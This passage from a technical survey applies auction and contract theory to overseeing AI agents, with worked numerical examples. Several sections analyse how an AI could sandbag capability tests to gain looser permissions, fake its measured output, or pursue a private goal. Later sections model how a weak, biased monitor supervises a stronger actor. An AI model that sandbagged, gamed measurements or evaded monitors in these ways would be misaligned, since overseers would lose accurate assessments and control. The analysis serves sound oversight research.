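Now let bidder 2 enter under two names, A and B, each bidding 8 for one item. The two bids total 16, so A and B each win an item. Without A, the others could get a total value of at most 8, whether bidder 1 won both items or B won one. With A present, B still wins an item that it claims to value at 8. A's presence therefore doesn't appear to reduce the others' total value, so A pays nothing. By the same calculation, B also pays nothing.

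| How bidder 2 enters | Winner | Bidder 2's gain | Seller's revenue | True value of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One honest bid of 6 for the pair | Bidder 1 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| One false bid of 16 for the pair | Bidder 2 | −2 | 8 | 6 |
| Two names, each bidding 8 for one item | Bidder 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that each bidder is separate from "the others". Bidder 2 now controls one of the others, so it can influence the W that sets each name's payment. Adding a name is an action on the mechanism because it changes the number of participants.

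Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, studied the problem because a new e-mail address costs almost nothing and an internet seller can hardly establish who is behind it. In a milder example, a bidder values each of two items at 7 and faces a rival who would pay 12 for the pair. Under one name, the bidder pays 12. Under two names, each truthfully bidding 7 for one item, the bidder pays 5 per item, or 10 in total. The items still go to the bidder who values them most, and only the seller is worse off.

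### What protection against false names costs

A false-name-proof auction is one in which bidding honestly under a single name is a dominant strategy even for a bidder who could use several. Selling all the goods as one bundle in a second-price auction achieves this, because an extra bid can only raise the price. But bundling can waste value. Suppose one bidder wants only the first item and values it at 7, another wants only the second and also values it at 7, and a third values the pair at 12. The bundle goes to the third bidder for a total value of 12, although giving the first two bidders the items they want would yield 14.

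Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof auction of several goods can always be efficient, that is, give the goods to the people who value them most. Suppose Ann wants only the first of two items and Bob only the second, and each values their item at 10. Carol wants the pair and values it at 12. An efficient auction sells to Ann and Bob. It would still do so if Ann's value were 3, since 3 + 10 is more than 12, but it could then charge her at most 3, or she would stay away. It must also charge her at most 3 when her value is 10, because otherwise she would claim a value of 3. The same limit applies to Bob.

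Next suppose that Bob loses interest and Ann values each item at 10, or 20 for the pair. She could enter under two names, repeat Ann's and Bob's earlier bids, and pay at most 6 in total, so a false-name-proof auction must charge her no more than 6 when she enters under one name. Now suppose Ann values each item at 5. An efficient auction would give the pair to Carol, who values it at 12, while Ann values it at 10. But if Ann claims to value each item at 10, she gets the pair for at most 6 and gains at least 4, so she has a reason to lie.

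The seller can keep VCG and its efficiency if a newcomer never adds more to the total value when more bidders are already present. Yokoo and colleagues show that under this condition, bidders can't gain by using false names. The example with two names violates the condition. When only bidder 1 is present, adding A leaves the total at 8, but when B is also present, adding A raises it from 8 to 16. The condition holds when the seller offers several units of the same good and each additional unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before.

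The condition must hold for the bids as well as for the bidders' true values, because one bid that violates it can make it profitable for another bidder to use false names. A seller relying on this result therefore has to reject bids that violate the condition.

For goods that are worth more together than apart, designers have looked for rules that lose less value than always selling everything as a single bundle. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2000), in *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids*, proposed LDS, which withstands false names but doesn't guarantee efficiency. In their simulations, it could create more value than bundling. Todo, Iwasaki and colleagues (2009), in *Characterizing False-name-proof Allocation Rules in Combinatorial Auctions*, identified a condition that separates allocation rules that can be made false-name-proof from those that can't.

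### Bidders who act together

A dominant strategy is best for one participant acting alone, but not necessarily for several who coordinate. In a second-price auction where two bidders value the item at 10 and 8, the second can bid 0 as a favour to the first. The second would have lost anyway, and the first now pays nothing instead of 8.

In VCG auctions, two colluding bidders can both gain without paying each other. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, one bidder values two items at 10 and 9, the other values them at 9 and 10, and each values the pair at 18. If both bid honestly, each wins its favourite item and pays 8, for a gain of 2. If each pretends to have no interest in the other's favourite, each still wins its own favourite but pays nothing, for a gain of 10, and the seller's revenue falls from 16 to 0.

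A mechanism is group-strategyproof if no group can lie in a way that makes at least one member better off and none worse off. The auction in the two-colluder example is false-name-proof, because each bidder values the pair at less than the sum of its values for the two items, but it isn't group-strategyproof. A mechanism can also be group-strategyproof without being false-name-proof. Suppose the seller posts a price of 5 and draws the winner at random from everyone who claims to value the item at more than that. No group gains by lying about values, but a bidder with one rival can raise its chance of winning from 1/2 to 9/10 by entering under nine names.

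Making the auction resistant to groups also makes it less efficient. If the bidders value the item at 12 and 8, the random draw gives it to the second bidder half the time, so the average value is 10 instead of 12. A better payment rule would not recover the difference. Li notes that once the seller has fixed how the winner is chosen, requiring dominant strategies leaves essentially one possible payment rule. For a seller who always sells to the bidder with the highest value and charges losers nothing, that is the second-price rule, which the favour between bidders defeats.

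The definition of group-strategyproofness also does not cover payments between members. With the posted price of 5, the bidder with a value of 12 expects to gain 3.5 from the draw, and the bidder with a value of 8 expects to gain 1.5. If the first pays the second 2.5 to stay out, the first gains 12 − 5 − 2.5 = 4.5 for certain and the second gains 2.5. Both are better off, and the seller sees only an auction with one bidder.

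### Helping participants who reason poorly

Dominant strategies can also fail because participants don't recognise them. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains, and that bidder pays the price on the clock. Deciding when to quit is strategically equivalent to choosing a bid in a second-price auction, so standard theory predicts the same results. But in laboratory experiments, people play the dominant strategy much more often in the clock auction.

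Li explains the difference by comparing best and worst outcomes. A strategy is obviously dominant if, from the first point where an alternative departs from it, its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the alternative's best. Suppose the item is worth 10 to a bidder and the clock price is 6. Quitting gains nothing, and staying with a plan to quit at 10 also gains nothing at worst, so staying is obviously right.

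With sealed bids, by contrast, a bid of 11 might win the item at 8, for a gain of 2, while a bid of 10 might lose and gain nothing. To see that 11 is no better, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid and notice that whenever 11 wins at 8, so does 10. Li calls this contingent reasoning, and proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when someone incapable of such reasoning can recognise it as dominant.

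Li also tested three pairs of mechanisms in an experiment. The two mechanisms in each pair produced the same outcomes under honest play, but only one was obviously strategy-proof, meaning that each participant had an obviously dominant strategy. In all three pairs, people played the dominant strategy significantly more often in the obviously strategy-proof version, and the difference persisted after five rounds with feedback.

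The same mechanisms also require less trust in the overseer. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the seller could invent a rival bid just below the winning bid, and the winner could not check it. In a clock auction, a bidder does best to stay in until the price reaches their value, even if the seller has invented the rivals, although the invented rivals may still push up the price. Li proves that a rule is obviously strategy-proof exactly when an overseer can carry it out by making each participant only promises that the participant could detect it breaking.

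Simplicity limits what an overseer can achieve. In Li and Dworczak's example of a trading platform with two dealers, the platform earns an average of 1/5 with the best obviously strategy-proof mechanism and 4/15 with the best strategy-proof one. With another mechanism, a dealer is unsure what to do, but trade takes place whichever way the dealer decides, and the platform always earns 1/3.

They also show that an extra action can help the overseer. Suppose a clock auction lets bidders jump to a higher price. A bidder with a value of 10 who doesn't reason through the cases might jump from 5 to 9 and pay 9, even though its only rival would have quit at 8. If nobody jumps, the seller earns the same as it would without the option. The seller added this action knowing its effects, which is not true of an action that the agent discovers.

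Obvious strategy-proofness helps participants choose well among the moves the mechanism gives them, so it matters less for an agent that can already reason through every case. It offers no general protection against moves outside the mechanism. Li assumes that the mechanism describes the entire interaction, so one participant cannot later send another money or throw a brick through the other's window, and notes that such moves often leave participants with no dominant strategy. In a clock auction between bidders with values of 10 and 8, the first can pay the second 3 to quit at the start. The first bidder then gets the item for 3 instead of 8, and the second gets 3 instead of nothing.

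## Theory: worst-case contracts when some actions are unknown

A seller has to know every bid a participant can make to prove that honest bidding is a dominant strategy, but an overseer who gives an agent a difficult job rarely knows everything the agent could do. The overseer may know one good way to do the work, while the agent knows others, including some that take less effort and produce less. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) asked what such an overseer can still guarantee itself.

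In his model, the overseer sees the output y but not the agent's action. The output is a number that measures what the work is worth to the overseer, who fixes in advance a payment w(y) for each possible output. The payment could be money, computing time or anything else that the agent wants and the overseer gives up. An action consists of a cost to the agent and a probability distribution over outputs. Two tricks with the same cost and distribution therefore count as one action, so the model can cover tricks that nobody has described.

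The overseer knows some of the agent's actions. The true action set may be any set that contains them, and the overseer assigns no probabilities to these sets. The agent knows its whole set and takes the action with the highest expected payment minus cost. The overseer's payoff is the output minus the payment. Like Chung and Ely's cautious seller, the overseer picks the contract that maximizes its lowest expected payoff over all possible action sets.

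### What a share of the output guarantees

Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort* gives an example in which the overseer knows of an action that yields 90 at a cost of 10 to the agent, and pays the agent one third of whatever it produces. If the action always yields exactly 90, the agent receives 30 and nets 20 after the cost. The overseer keeps the other 60.

Now suppose the agent also has other actions. It can still take the known one, so it will only choose an action that leaves it at least 20 on average after costs. Since costs are never negative, its expected payment is also at least 20. The overseer keeps two units for every unit it pays, so it expects at least 40, whatever the agent's other actions are.

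The worst case is a new action that costs the agent nothing and yields slightly more than 60. The agent would get slightly more than 20 from it, so it switches, and the overseer's payoff falls from 60 to about 40. In a coding job, the new action could be a hasty patch that fixes two thirds of the problem.

The agent has abandoned the intended action here, so the contract is not incentive-compatible for the larger action set, but it still guarantees the overseer a minimum payoff. A larger action set cannot make the agent worse off, and because the contract pays the agent a fixed share, a minimum payoff for the agent implies one for the overseer.

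### Choosing the share

Let the known action have expected output E and cost c, and let the agent's share be α. The known action is worth αE − c to the agent, and the overseer keeps (1 − α)/α for each unit it pays. Its guarantee is therefore

(1 − α)/α × (αE − c) = E + c − αE − c/α.

A small share gives the agent little reason to prefer productive work, and a large one gives away too much of the output. The sum αE + c/α is smallest when its two terms are equal, which happens at α = √(c/E). The guarantee is then

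E + c − 2√(cE) = (√E − √c)².

In the example, the best share is √(10/90) = 1/3 and the guarantee is (√90 − √10)² = 40.

| Agent's share | Overseer's payoff from the known action | Guarantee | Output of the worst new action, which costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 80 | 0 | just above 0 |
| 1/5 | 72 | 32 | just above 40 |
| 1/3 | 60 | 40 | just above 60 |
| 1/2 | 45 | 35 | just above 70 |

If the overseer were certain that it knew every action, it would pay one ninth, which just covers the agent's cost. Protecting against unknown actions therefore costs the overseer 20 if none exist.

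With several known actions, the overseer calculates (√E − √c)² for each and sets the share for the action with the highest result, which may not be the one with the largest surplus. An action that yields 144 at a cost of 49 creates a surplus of 95, compared with 80 for the action in the example, but its guarantee is only (12 − 7)² = 25. When honest work costs the agent more, the agent has a stronger incentive to switch to a low-cost substitute.

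The overseer can also gain by making honest work easier. If better tools cut the cost of the known action from 10 to 2.5, the best share falls to one sixth and the guarantee rises to 62.5.

### Why other contracts guarantee no more

Suppose the overseer instead pays 11 when output reaches 90 and nothing otherwise. The known action is worth 1 to the agent and leaves the overseer with 79, 19 more than under the one-third share. But if the agent also has a free action that reaches 90 with probability slightly above 1/11 and otherwise produces nothing, that action is worth slightly more than 1 to the agent. The agent then switches to it, and the overseer's expected payoff drops to about 79/11, or 7.2.

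The low payment causes this failure. A contract that pays 30 at the same threshold guarantees 40, the same as the one-third share, because the known action reaches 90 every time. The shape of the contract matters when the known action's output is uncertain. Suppose the action yields 60 or 120 with equal probability, still at a cost of 10. The one-third share gives the same figures as before. A contract that pays 60 only if output reaches 120 also pays 30 on average and leaves the overseer with 60 from the known action. But a free action that reaches 120 one time in three, and otherwise produces nothing, is worth 20 to the agent and leaves the overseer with only 20 on average.

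Carroll proves that some linear contract, one that pays a fixed share of output, does at least as well as any other contract. The threshold contract illustrates the proof. On a plot of payment against output, it passes through (0, 0), (60, 0) and (120, 60). The agent can mix outputs to reach any average output and payment in the triangle formed by these points. In the worst case, the average output is 40 and the average payment is 20.

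The straight line that passes through this worst point and never falls below the contract runs from (0, 0) to (120, 60). This line is itself a contract that pays half of the output. It pays at least as much as the old contract at every output, so the known action cannot be worth less to the agent, and here its value rises from 20 to 35. The overseer still keeps one unit for each unit it pays, as in the worst case, so its guarantee also rises from 20 to 35. For some contracts the line starts above zero, which means that it includes a fixed payment. The overseer can drop this payment because it doesn't affect which action the agent prefers. Once the contract is linear, the overseer can adjust the share it pays, and paying one third raises the guarantee to 40.

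Carroll shows that only linear contracts reach the best guarantee if every known action apart from idling can produce every possible output. The guarantees are the same if the agent has at most one unknown action, though that action could be almost anything. If the overseer could assume that unknown actions resemble the known ones, a linear contract might no longer be best.

The worst new actions in these examples cost the agent nothing, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose the overseer knows that producing an average output of y costs at least y/18. Under the one-third share, a new action is then worth at most y/3 − y/18 to the agent, so its average output must be at least 72 for it to be worth 20. This raises the guarantee from 40 to 48. Carroll proves that some linear contract is still best when the overseer knows a minimum cost that rises in proportion to output or faster. Such a minimum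 may stop holding as AI systems become more capable, as may the minimum effort of 4 in the earlier coding example.

Carroll proves that offering the agent several contracts, so that its choice reveals what it can do, doesn't raise the guarantee either.

### Drawing the share at random

An overseer that knew the agent's full action set before choosing the contract could always earn more than the guarantee. So no single action set is the worst for every contract. This suggests that the overseer might gain by choosing its contract at random, a question Carroll left open.

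Kambhampati (2022) proved in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that randomizing between two linear contracts can guarantee the overseer more than the best single one, provided that the best single share is above zero. Suppose the overseer draws a share of 1/3 or 30 per cent with equal probability and shows the agent the result. If the share were always 30 per cent, the worst new action would be a free one that yields 56.7, which leaves the overseer with 39.7. Under the mixture, an agent with only that new action returns to the known action when the share is 1/3, and the overseer then gets 60. An agent that also has a free action yielding 60 chooses it under both shares. This is the worst case for the mixture, and it gives the overseer 40 or 42, for an average of 41.

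Two teams then independently found the best mixture: Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, and Kambhampati, Toikka and Vohra. They combined their work in Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*. Every contract in the best mixture is linear. The overseer draws the share between 0 and a maximum s, and the probability that the share is at most α is ln(1 − α)/ln(1 − s), where ln is the natural logarithm. With one known action, the guarantee is

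(sE − c)/(−ln(1 − s)),

and the overseer picks the s that makes it largest. In the example, s is about 0.43 and the guarantee is about 51.

The formula follows from how the agent's payoff changes with its share. When the share rises by a small amount, the agent's best payoff rises by that amount times its output. These increases, added up from a share of 0 to a share of s, must total at least the agent's payoff at s, which is at least 0.433 × 90 − 10, or about 29. When the agent's share is α, the overseer keeps 1 − α of the output, but the mixture chooses α with probability density proportional to 1/(1 − α), so the two factors cancel. The overseer's average payoff is therefore at least 29 divided by −ln(1 − s), or about 29/0.567 ≈ 51.

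The mixture does worse than a fixed share of one third in the favourable case where the agent can only idle or take the known action. The overseer then averages about 51 instead of 60, because about one time in five the share is below one ninth and the known action isn't worth the agent's effort. In the worst case, the overseer averages 11 more with the mixture than with the fixed share.

Randomising helps more when honest work costs more. If the known action costs 80 instead of 10, the best fixed share guarantees about 0.3 and the best mixture about 2.1. Kambhampati and colleagues show that the ratio between the two guarantees has no upper limit. They also show that the overseer doesn't need to commit to the mixture. Against the worst action set, every share in the range earns it the same amount, so it has no reason to redraw.

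However, the gain disappears if new actions can depend on the draw. In the two-share mixture, if the share drawn is one third, the agent would then have the action that yields 60. If it is 30 per cent, the agent would have only the action that yields 56.7. The overseer would average 39.8, slightly less than with a fixed share of one third. Peng and Tang note that no mixture can beat the best fixed contract in this situation.

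For an AI system, the higher guarantee might not hold if the overseer draws the share first and then trains the model under it, because the model could learn different shortcuts under different shares. The overseer can avoid this by drawing the share just before giving a finished model a task, when the model's abilities are already in place.

### Teams, supervisors and repeated contracts

An AI system may delegate work to other systems, forming a group whose internal arrangements the overseer doesn't know. Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, identify two conditions under which a linear contract is still best. The first, "richness", requires that if the overseer thinks the group might produce one distribution of outputs, it also thinks the group might produce any other with the same average output and a higher average payment. The second, "responsiveness",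 requires the group to react sensibly to pay. If a new contract pays at least as much as the old one for everything the group might have chosen under the old one, and no more for some option it would not have chosen, the group must still not choose that option.

They apply the conditions to a supervisor who receives a contract from the overseer and writes another for the agent. A linear contract is best for the overseer if the supervisor knows all the agent's actions, or if the supervisor may know more than the overseer but prepares for further unknown actions. It is not always best if the supervisor knows only the actions the overseer knows, because the supervisor's own precautions can then violate responsiveness.

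Dai and Toikka extended the theory to an overseer who contracts with a team, and Peng and Tang generalised their random mixture to that model. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, considers an overseer who knows every action and its average output, but not how widely the output varies around that average. A linear contract is again best in the worst case, because its expected payment depends only on the average.

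Repeated contracts also let the overseer learn. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (Liu, 2022) studies an overseer who hires one agent after another and observes each agent's action and its cost. What the overseer can infer depends on whether the action set can grow between agents. Suppose the first agent receives a one-third share and takes the known action. If the second agent has the same action set, the overseer can rule out any free action that yields more than 60, since the first agent would have preferred it. Repeating the contract then guarantees 60, assuming agents break ties in the overseer's favour.

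If the set may have grown, the second agent could have a free action that the first one lacked, so the same contract guarantees only 40. This is the more natural assumption when the agents are successive versions of an AI model.

Liu proves that a linear contract remains best in every round when the set of actions can grow, whatever happened in earlier rounds. With two rounds and one known action, the overseer should start by offering a larger share than it would in a single round, because a larger share is more likely to reveal a productive unknown action. If the set is fixed, the overseer should start by offering a smaller share, because it can profitably reuse a contract that has already ruled out some actions.

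### How an AI system could break the assumptions

Carroll's guarantee covers unlisted actions, as well as listed ones that the overseer wrongly thought the agent couldn't take. It doesn't cover every action that interferes with the mechanism itself, because payment depends on measured output and the overseer must value that output. Suppose an AI system with a one-third share can make the instrument read 90 without producing anything. The system collects 30, and the overseer loses 30 instead of gaining at least 40. Unmeasured harm causes a similar failure, even without tampering.

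Linear contracts do resist one way of manipulating the mechanism, in which an agent poses as several participants. If a contract pays one third of output, an agent that splits its output between two identities still receives one third of the total. If the contract also included a fixed payment for each participant, the agent could earn more by adding identities.

The model also needs a lowest possible output, which the examples set at zero. An AI agent with access to a company's systems could cause large losses, for example by deleting a customer database. If the overseer knows that output can fall no lower than −L, Carroll's result still applies, but the agent's share is now a share of y + L. In the example, the best guarantee becomes 100 − 2√(10(90 + L)). It falls from 40 to 20 when L is 70, and reaches zero when L is 160. The overseer can't simply pay one third of any positive output and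 nothing for losses. With L at 70, an agent could then take a free gamble that yields 90 two thirds of the time and −70 otherwise. The agent expects 20 from this gamble, and the overseer expects less than 17. Backups and restricted access therefore raise the guarantee by limiting L.

The theory also assumes that the overseer can never charge the agent, which may make the overseer's problem harder than it is in practice. If the overseer could charge, it would demand 80 in advance and let the agent keep the entire output. The agent would break even on the known action, and the overseer would have 80 whatever else the agent could do. An AI model with no money of its own can't make such a payment, but a developer can subtract points from its training score.

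Giving points also takes no money from the developer, so it can strengthen the agent's incentives without paying more. If the agent receives r points for each unit of output, the known action is worth 90r − 10 to it, and any action it prefers must yield at least 90 − 10/r. The guaranteed output is 80 with r = 1 and 89 with r = 10. The developer can bring the guarantee on measured output close to 90, the known action's output, by raising r. But larger rewards also increase the gain from falsifying the measurement, as they did for the coding agent that could make its tests report a pass.

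The agent must also want the payment more than anything it could gain by other means. Suppose an AI has a goal of its own that it can pursue while producing nothing. Under the one-third share, the known action is worth 20 to the AI, so a private benefit of slightly more than 20 would draw it away and leave the overseer with nothing. If the overseer knows that such benefits never exceed 30, it can raise the share to two thirds and guarantee itself 10. If they could reach 80, the entire surplus from the known action, no contract guarantees the overseer a positive payoff. Carroll therefore says that the contract model doesn't suit cases where an agent might steal all the output for itself. A contract also doesn't help if the agent is indifferent to the payment, as the AI models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiments seemed to be.

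Finally, the guarantee requires that the agent can take the known action at roughly the cost the overseer believes. A model that hides abilities doesn't threaten the guarantee, because hidden abilities count as unknown actions. Bergemann and colleagues study what an overseer can do about such hiding when it knows every action that might exist. Carroll's guarantee is in danger when the overseer overestimates how easily the model can do honest work. If the known action costs the agent 25 instead of 10, the agent nets only 5 from it under the one-third share, and the overseer's guarantee falls from 40 to 10. If it costs 30 or more, the share guarantees nothing.

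## Theory: AI agents that hide capabilities from a designer who knows all possible actions

In Carroll's model, the overseer can't raise its guaranteed payoff by letting the agent reveal what it can do. AI developers still seek this information by testing a model, and they set its permissions according to its score. A model that expects this may sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Bergemann and colleagues study what an overseer can still achieve if, unlike the overseer in Carroll's model, it knows every possible action and is unsure only about which actions the system can take and what its preferences are.

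### What an agent can claim about itself

The framework describes an agent by its type, which consists of its preferences, the actions it can carry out, its beliefs about the situation, and the quality of the information it will receive later. Only the agent knows its type. The agent first makes a report, which could be a test score, an interview or a record of past behaviour. The overseer's rules then recommend an action and attach a reward to each possible action. Finally, the agent receives its new information and acts.

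An agent can conceal a capability but cannot fake one. A model that can break into a server can fail a hacking test on purpose, but a model that can't has no way to pass. The overseer therefore has fewer incentive constraints to satisfy. If models differ only in having low, medium or high skill, six false reports are conceivable, but only the three that understate skill are feasible. A misaligned model, however, may be able to fake aligned preferences by giving every answer that an aligned model would give.

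The list must still cover double deviations, in which an agent lies and then disobeys. Suppose models that fail the hacking test get internet access and models that pass work offline. A skilled model might value passing and working properly at 5, passing and misbehaving offline at 3, failing on purpose and working properly at 4, and failing on purpose and misusing the internet at 9. The rule then isn't incentive-compatible, even though lying alone and disobeying alone are both worse for the model than doing neither.

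A result called the revelation principle narrows the overseer's search through countless possible tests and interviews. If a mechanism achieves an outcome in equilibrium, a simpler mechanism can achieve it too, by asking the agent for its type and making honesty and obedience the agent's best choice. In the proof, the overseer hears the agent's report and then makes the moves that the reported type would have made in the original mechanism. If an agent could gain by lying to this overseer, it could have gained in the original mechanism by making the same moves itself, so the original outcome would not have been an equilibrium. This step requires that an agent that can pass as another type can also make every move available to that type.

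The principle identifies the outcomes an overseer could reach. It guarantees only that the desired outcome is one equilibrium of the rules, which may have others. So it doesn't mean that developers should simply ask models what they can do.

### What rewards for actions cannot achieve

An overseer cannot induce some policies even with unlimited rewards. Suppose an AI assistant can tell safe files from risky ones, but the overseer sees only whether the assistant opens a file. The overseer wants it to open the safe files and leave the risky ones alone. Opening a file is worth 1 to the assistant if the file is safe and 3 if it is risky, and leaving a file alone is worth 0.

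To protect the risky files, the overseer has to offer a reward of at least 3 for leaving a file alone, but the assistant would then leave the safe files alone too. Forbidding it to open files has the same effect. If opening a risky file were worth only 0.5 to the assistant, any reward between 0.5 and 1 would keep it from opening the risky files but not the safe ones.

Bergemann and colleagues give an exact test for such cases, a version of what economists call cyclical monotonicity. No reward schedule can support a policy if, around some loop of situations, the agent would gain in total by replacing its assigned action in each situation with the action assigned in the next. With the original values, the assistant loses 1 by swapping on safe files and gains 3 by swapping on risky ones, so the policy fails. A similar test applies to loops of false reports, where the agent can choose its best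 action after each lie. A policy that the agent can physically carry out is achievable exactly when it passes both tests.

These limits apply when rewards depend only on the action. If the overseer can find out afterwards which files were risky, it can set a separate reward for each combination of action and file, and the assistant then has no reason to open the risky ones.

### When testing defeats sandbagging

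The framework's main example concerns sandbagging. The overseer wants the AI's action to equal θ, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and loses the square of the difference between the two. The AI prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. For example, a purchasing agent might want to spend slightly more than each job needs. An AI of capability c can take any action up to c, and the overseer can impose a lower cap, such as a spending limit.

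An overseer that knew the AI's bias b and capability c would set the cap at 1 − b or c, whichever is lower. With a bias of 0.25 and a capability of at least 0.75, the cap is 0.75. This cap is best because it balances the AI's overspending on small jobs, which is at most 0.25, against its underspending on the largest jobs, which is also at most 0.25.

Now suppose the overseer doesn't know a particular AI's capability or bias, but knows how bias varies with capability. The AI can score at or below its true capability and always prefers a looser cap, so it will score honestly only if a higher score never brings a tighter cap.

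This condition is easy to meet if more capable models are less biased. Suppose the weaker model has capability 0.6 and bias 0.3, and the stronger has capability 1 and bias 0.1. The overseer's ideal caps are then 0.6 and 0.9. The stronger model gains nothing by imitating the weaker one, and the weaker one can't imitate the stronger, so the overseer does as well with testing as it would with full knowledge.

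The result reverses if more capable models are more biased. Suppose the two models are equally likely, the weaker has a capability of 0.8 and a bias of 0.1, and the stronger has a capability of 1 and a bias of 0.4. The ideal cap is 0.8 for the weaker model and 0.6 for the stronger, so the stronger model gains by sandbagging.

| Overseer's rule | Weaker model's cap | Stronger model's cap | Average loss |
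|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal caps, with full knowledge | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.042 |
| Ideal caps, based on test scores | 0.8 | 0.8, after sandbagging | 0.049 |
| Best single cap | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.047 |

Bergemann and colleagues prove that when bias rises with capability, no schedule of caps based on test scores does better than the best single cap. If bias first rises and then falls, the overseer should put models of intermediate capability under one cap and set a looser cap for models that demonstrate high capability.

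They consider only upper limits on the action, which are not always the best permission sets but came close in simulations. They also make a stronger assumption, that equally capable models have the same bias and that the overseer knows how bias varies with capability. A developer needs to know whether more capable models are more or less biased to tell whether testing will help, and the tests in this analysis don't measure this.

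Safety policies at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which the paper quotes, require stronger safeguards as measured capability rises. If a lower score therefore gives a model more freedom, a capable model has a reason to sandbag. The overseer could reduce this problem by making sandbagging harder, for example by injecting a small amount of noise into the model, which may reveal skills it was hiding. If this works, the model can no longer make some false reports, and the overseer can use caps that it would otherwise have had to abandon.

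### How far a model underperforms

In that example, sandbagging costs the AI nothing except the permissions that a higher score would bring. Tian considers a model that loses something by underperforming. A model with capability η that performs at level a pays a cost of ½(η − a)². The overseer uses the score with probability ω, and when it does, each unit of score reduces the chance of release by ν. If the model values release at B and discounts the future by a factor δ, it underperforms by

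η − a = δBων,

unless this would take the score below zero.

Suppose capability is 0.8, B is 2, δ is 0.9 and ν is 0.2. If the overseer always uses the score, the model underperforms by 0.36 and scores 0.44. If the overseer uses the score half the time, the model scores 0.62. It performs at full capability only if the score has no effect on release. A more accurate test would not help, because the test already measures performance perfectly.

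The shortfall is the same for every model whose score stays above zero, so an overseer that knew how much models value release could add the shortfall back to each score and recover the true capability. If models value release differently, a low score could mean either weak skills or a strong preference for release.

### Being unsure how biased an AI is

Bergemann and colleagues also study the value of knowing an AI's bias more precisely. They assume that every AI can take every action, so capability tests provide no information and an AI with one bias can imitate an AI with any other. The best rule is then a single cap at 1 − √m, where m is the average squared bias, provided that no possible bias exceeds this cap.

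Suppose training produces a bias of 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability. The best cap is then about 0.78, which gives the overseer an average loss of 0.033. A training method that always produced a bias of 0.2 would reduce the loss to 0.029. But if the possible biases are 0.3 and 0.5, the loss is 0.073, slightly less than the 0.075 from a method that always produces 0.4. The cap limits the harm from the more biased system, while the less biased one makes good use of its freedom to choose actions below it.

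The paper measures "interpretability" by how little the possible biases vary, so more interpretability in this sense can sometimes hurt. That doesn't mean learning about a particular system can hurt. In the second case, a tool that the AI couldn't mislead and that revealed whether the bias was 0.3 or 0.5 would reduce the average loss to 0.069, because the overseer could set the right cap for each bias.

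Reducing the AI's average bias and reducing the overseer's uncertainty about that bias each make the other more valuable. A better-aligned AI gets a looser cap, so the overseer can lose more by misjudging the bias.

### A weak monitor governing a strong actor

An overseer who can't judge the bias of a strong AI (the actor) might have a weaker AI (the monitor) that can, perhaps by reading the actor's written reasoning. In this example, the monitor learns the actor's bias but not the right action, θ. The monitor also has its own bias, w, so it prefers the action θ + w. The overseer decides how much power to give the monitor.

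With approval power, the monitor can either let the actor act freely or impose a fixed action of 1/2. With permission sets, it chooses which actions the actor may take. With reward design, it can assign any reward to each action.

| Monitor's power | Overseer's loss if the actor's bias is 0.3 | Overseer's loss if the actor is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.09 | 0 |
| Permission sets | 0.063 | 0.003 |
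| Reward design | 0.01 | 0.01 |

These figures assume a monitor bias of 0.1. When the actor's bias is 0.3, the monitor approves the actor, because the actor's preferred action is only 0.2 above the monitor's own. The overseer then loses 0.3² = 0.09. It would have lost only 0.083 if the monitor had rejected the actor, so the monitor's bias led it to approve an actor the overseer would have rejected.

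With permission sets, the monitor imposes a cap of 0.9, which limits the actor's overspending only on large jobs. With reward design, it deducts 0.4 for each unit of action. This removes 0.2 of the actor's bias and leaves the 0.1 the monitor wants. The resulting loss is 0.1² = 0.01.

If the actor is unbiased, reward design does harm because it lets the monitor push every action 0.1 too high, whereas approval doesn't change the actor's choices. Suppose the overseer knows that the actor has a bias of 0.3 with some probability and is otherwise unbiased. Approval is then best if this probability is below about 9 per cent, permission sets between 9 and 12 per cent, and reward design above that.

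### A menu that makes the monitor honest

The overseer can do better by fixing a menu of reward schedules in advance and letting the monitor choose only from that menu. The menu contains one schedule for each bias the actor might have, so choosing a schedule amounts to reporting the actor's bias. The overseer doesn't need to know the monitor's bias, only that it lies within some bound in either direction.

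Suppose the bound is 0.1. If the monitor reports an actor bias of β, the schedule deducts 2β for each unit of action, which cancels a bias of exactly β. The actor may take any action from 0 to 1. The schedule also permits two extreme actions, 1.8 and −0.8, which receive a bonus of 0.64 in addition to the usual deduction, and forbids everything else. The bonus is just large enough that the actor prefers 1.8 to 1 when its ideal action after the deduction is above 1, and prefers −0.8 to 0 when that ideal is below 0.

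If the actor's bias is 0.3 and the monitor reports 0.3, the actor takes the right action every time. The monitor would like every action to be 0.1 higher, so it loses 0.01. If it reported 0.2, the actor would keep a bias of 0.1, which is exactly what the monitor wants when θ is below 0.9. But when θ is above 0.9, the actor's ideal action exceeds 1, so the actor takes action 1.8 instead. This raises the monitor's average loss to 0.056, so it prefers to report honestly.

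Bergemann and colleagues prove that the overseer's loss is zero for every actor bias and every monitor bias within the bound if the extreme actions are far enough out. With a bound of 0.1, the upper extreme action must be above about 1.56. A looser bound requires more extreme actions.

The actor never takes the extreme actions as long as the monitor reads the actor's bias correctly. But suppose an honest monitor mistakes a bias of 0.3 for 0.25. The actor then takes the action 1.8 in 5 per cent of cases, and the overseer's average loss is 0.036. With unrestricted reward design, the same mistake would give a loss of only 0.0225. The menu removes the effect of the monitor's bias but increases the loss from the monitor's errors, because the overseer has left a very bad action available and attached a bonus to it.

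### Using agents against each other

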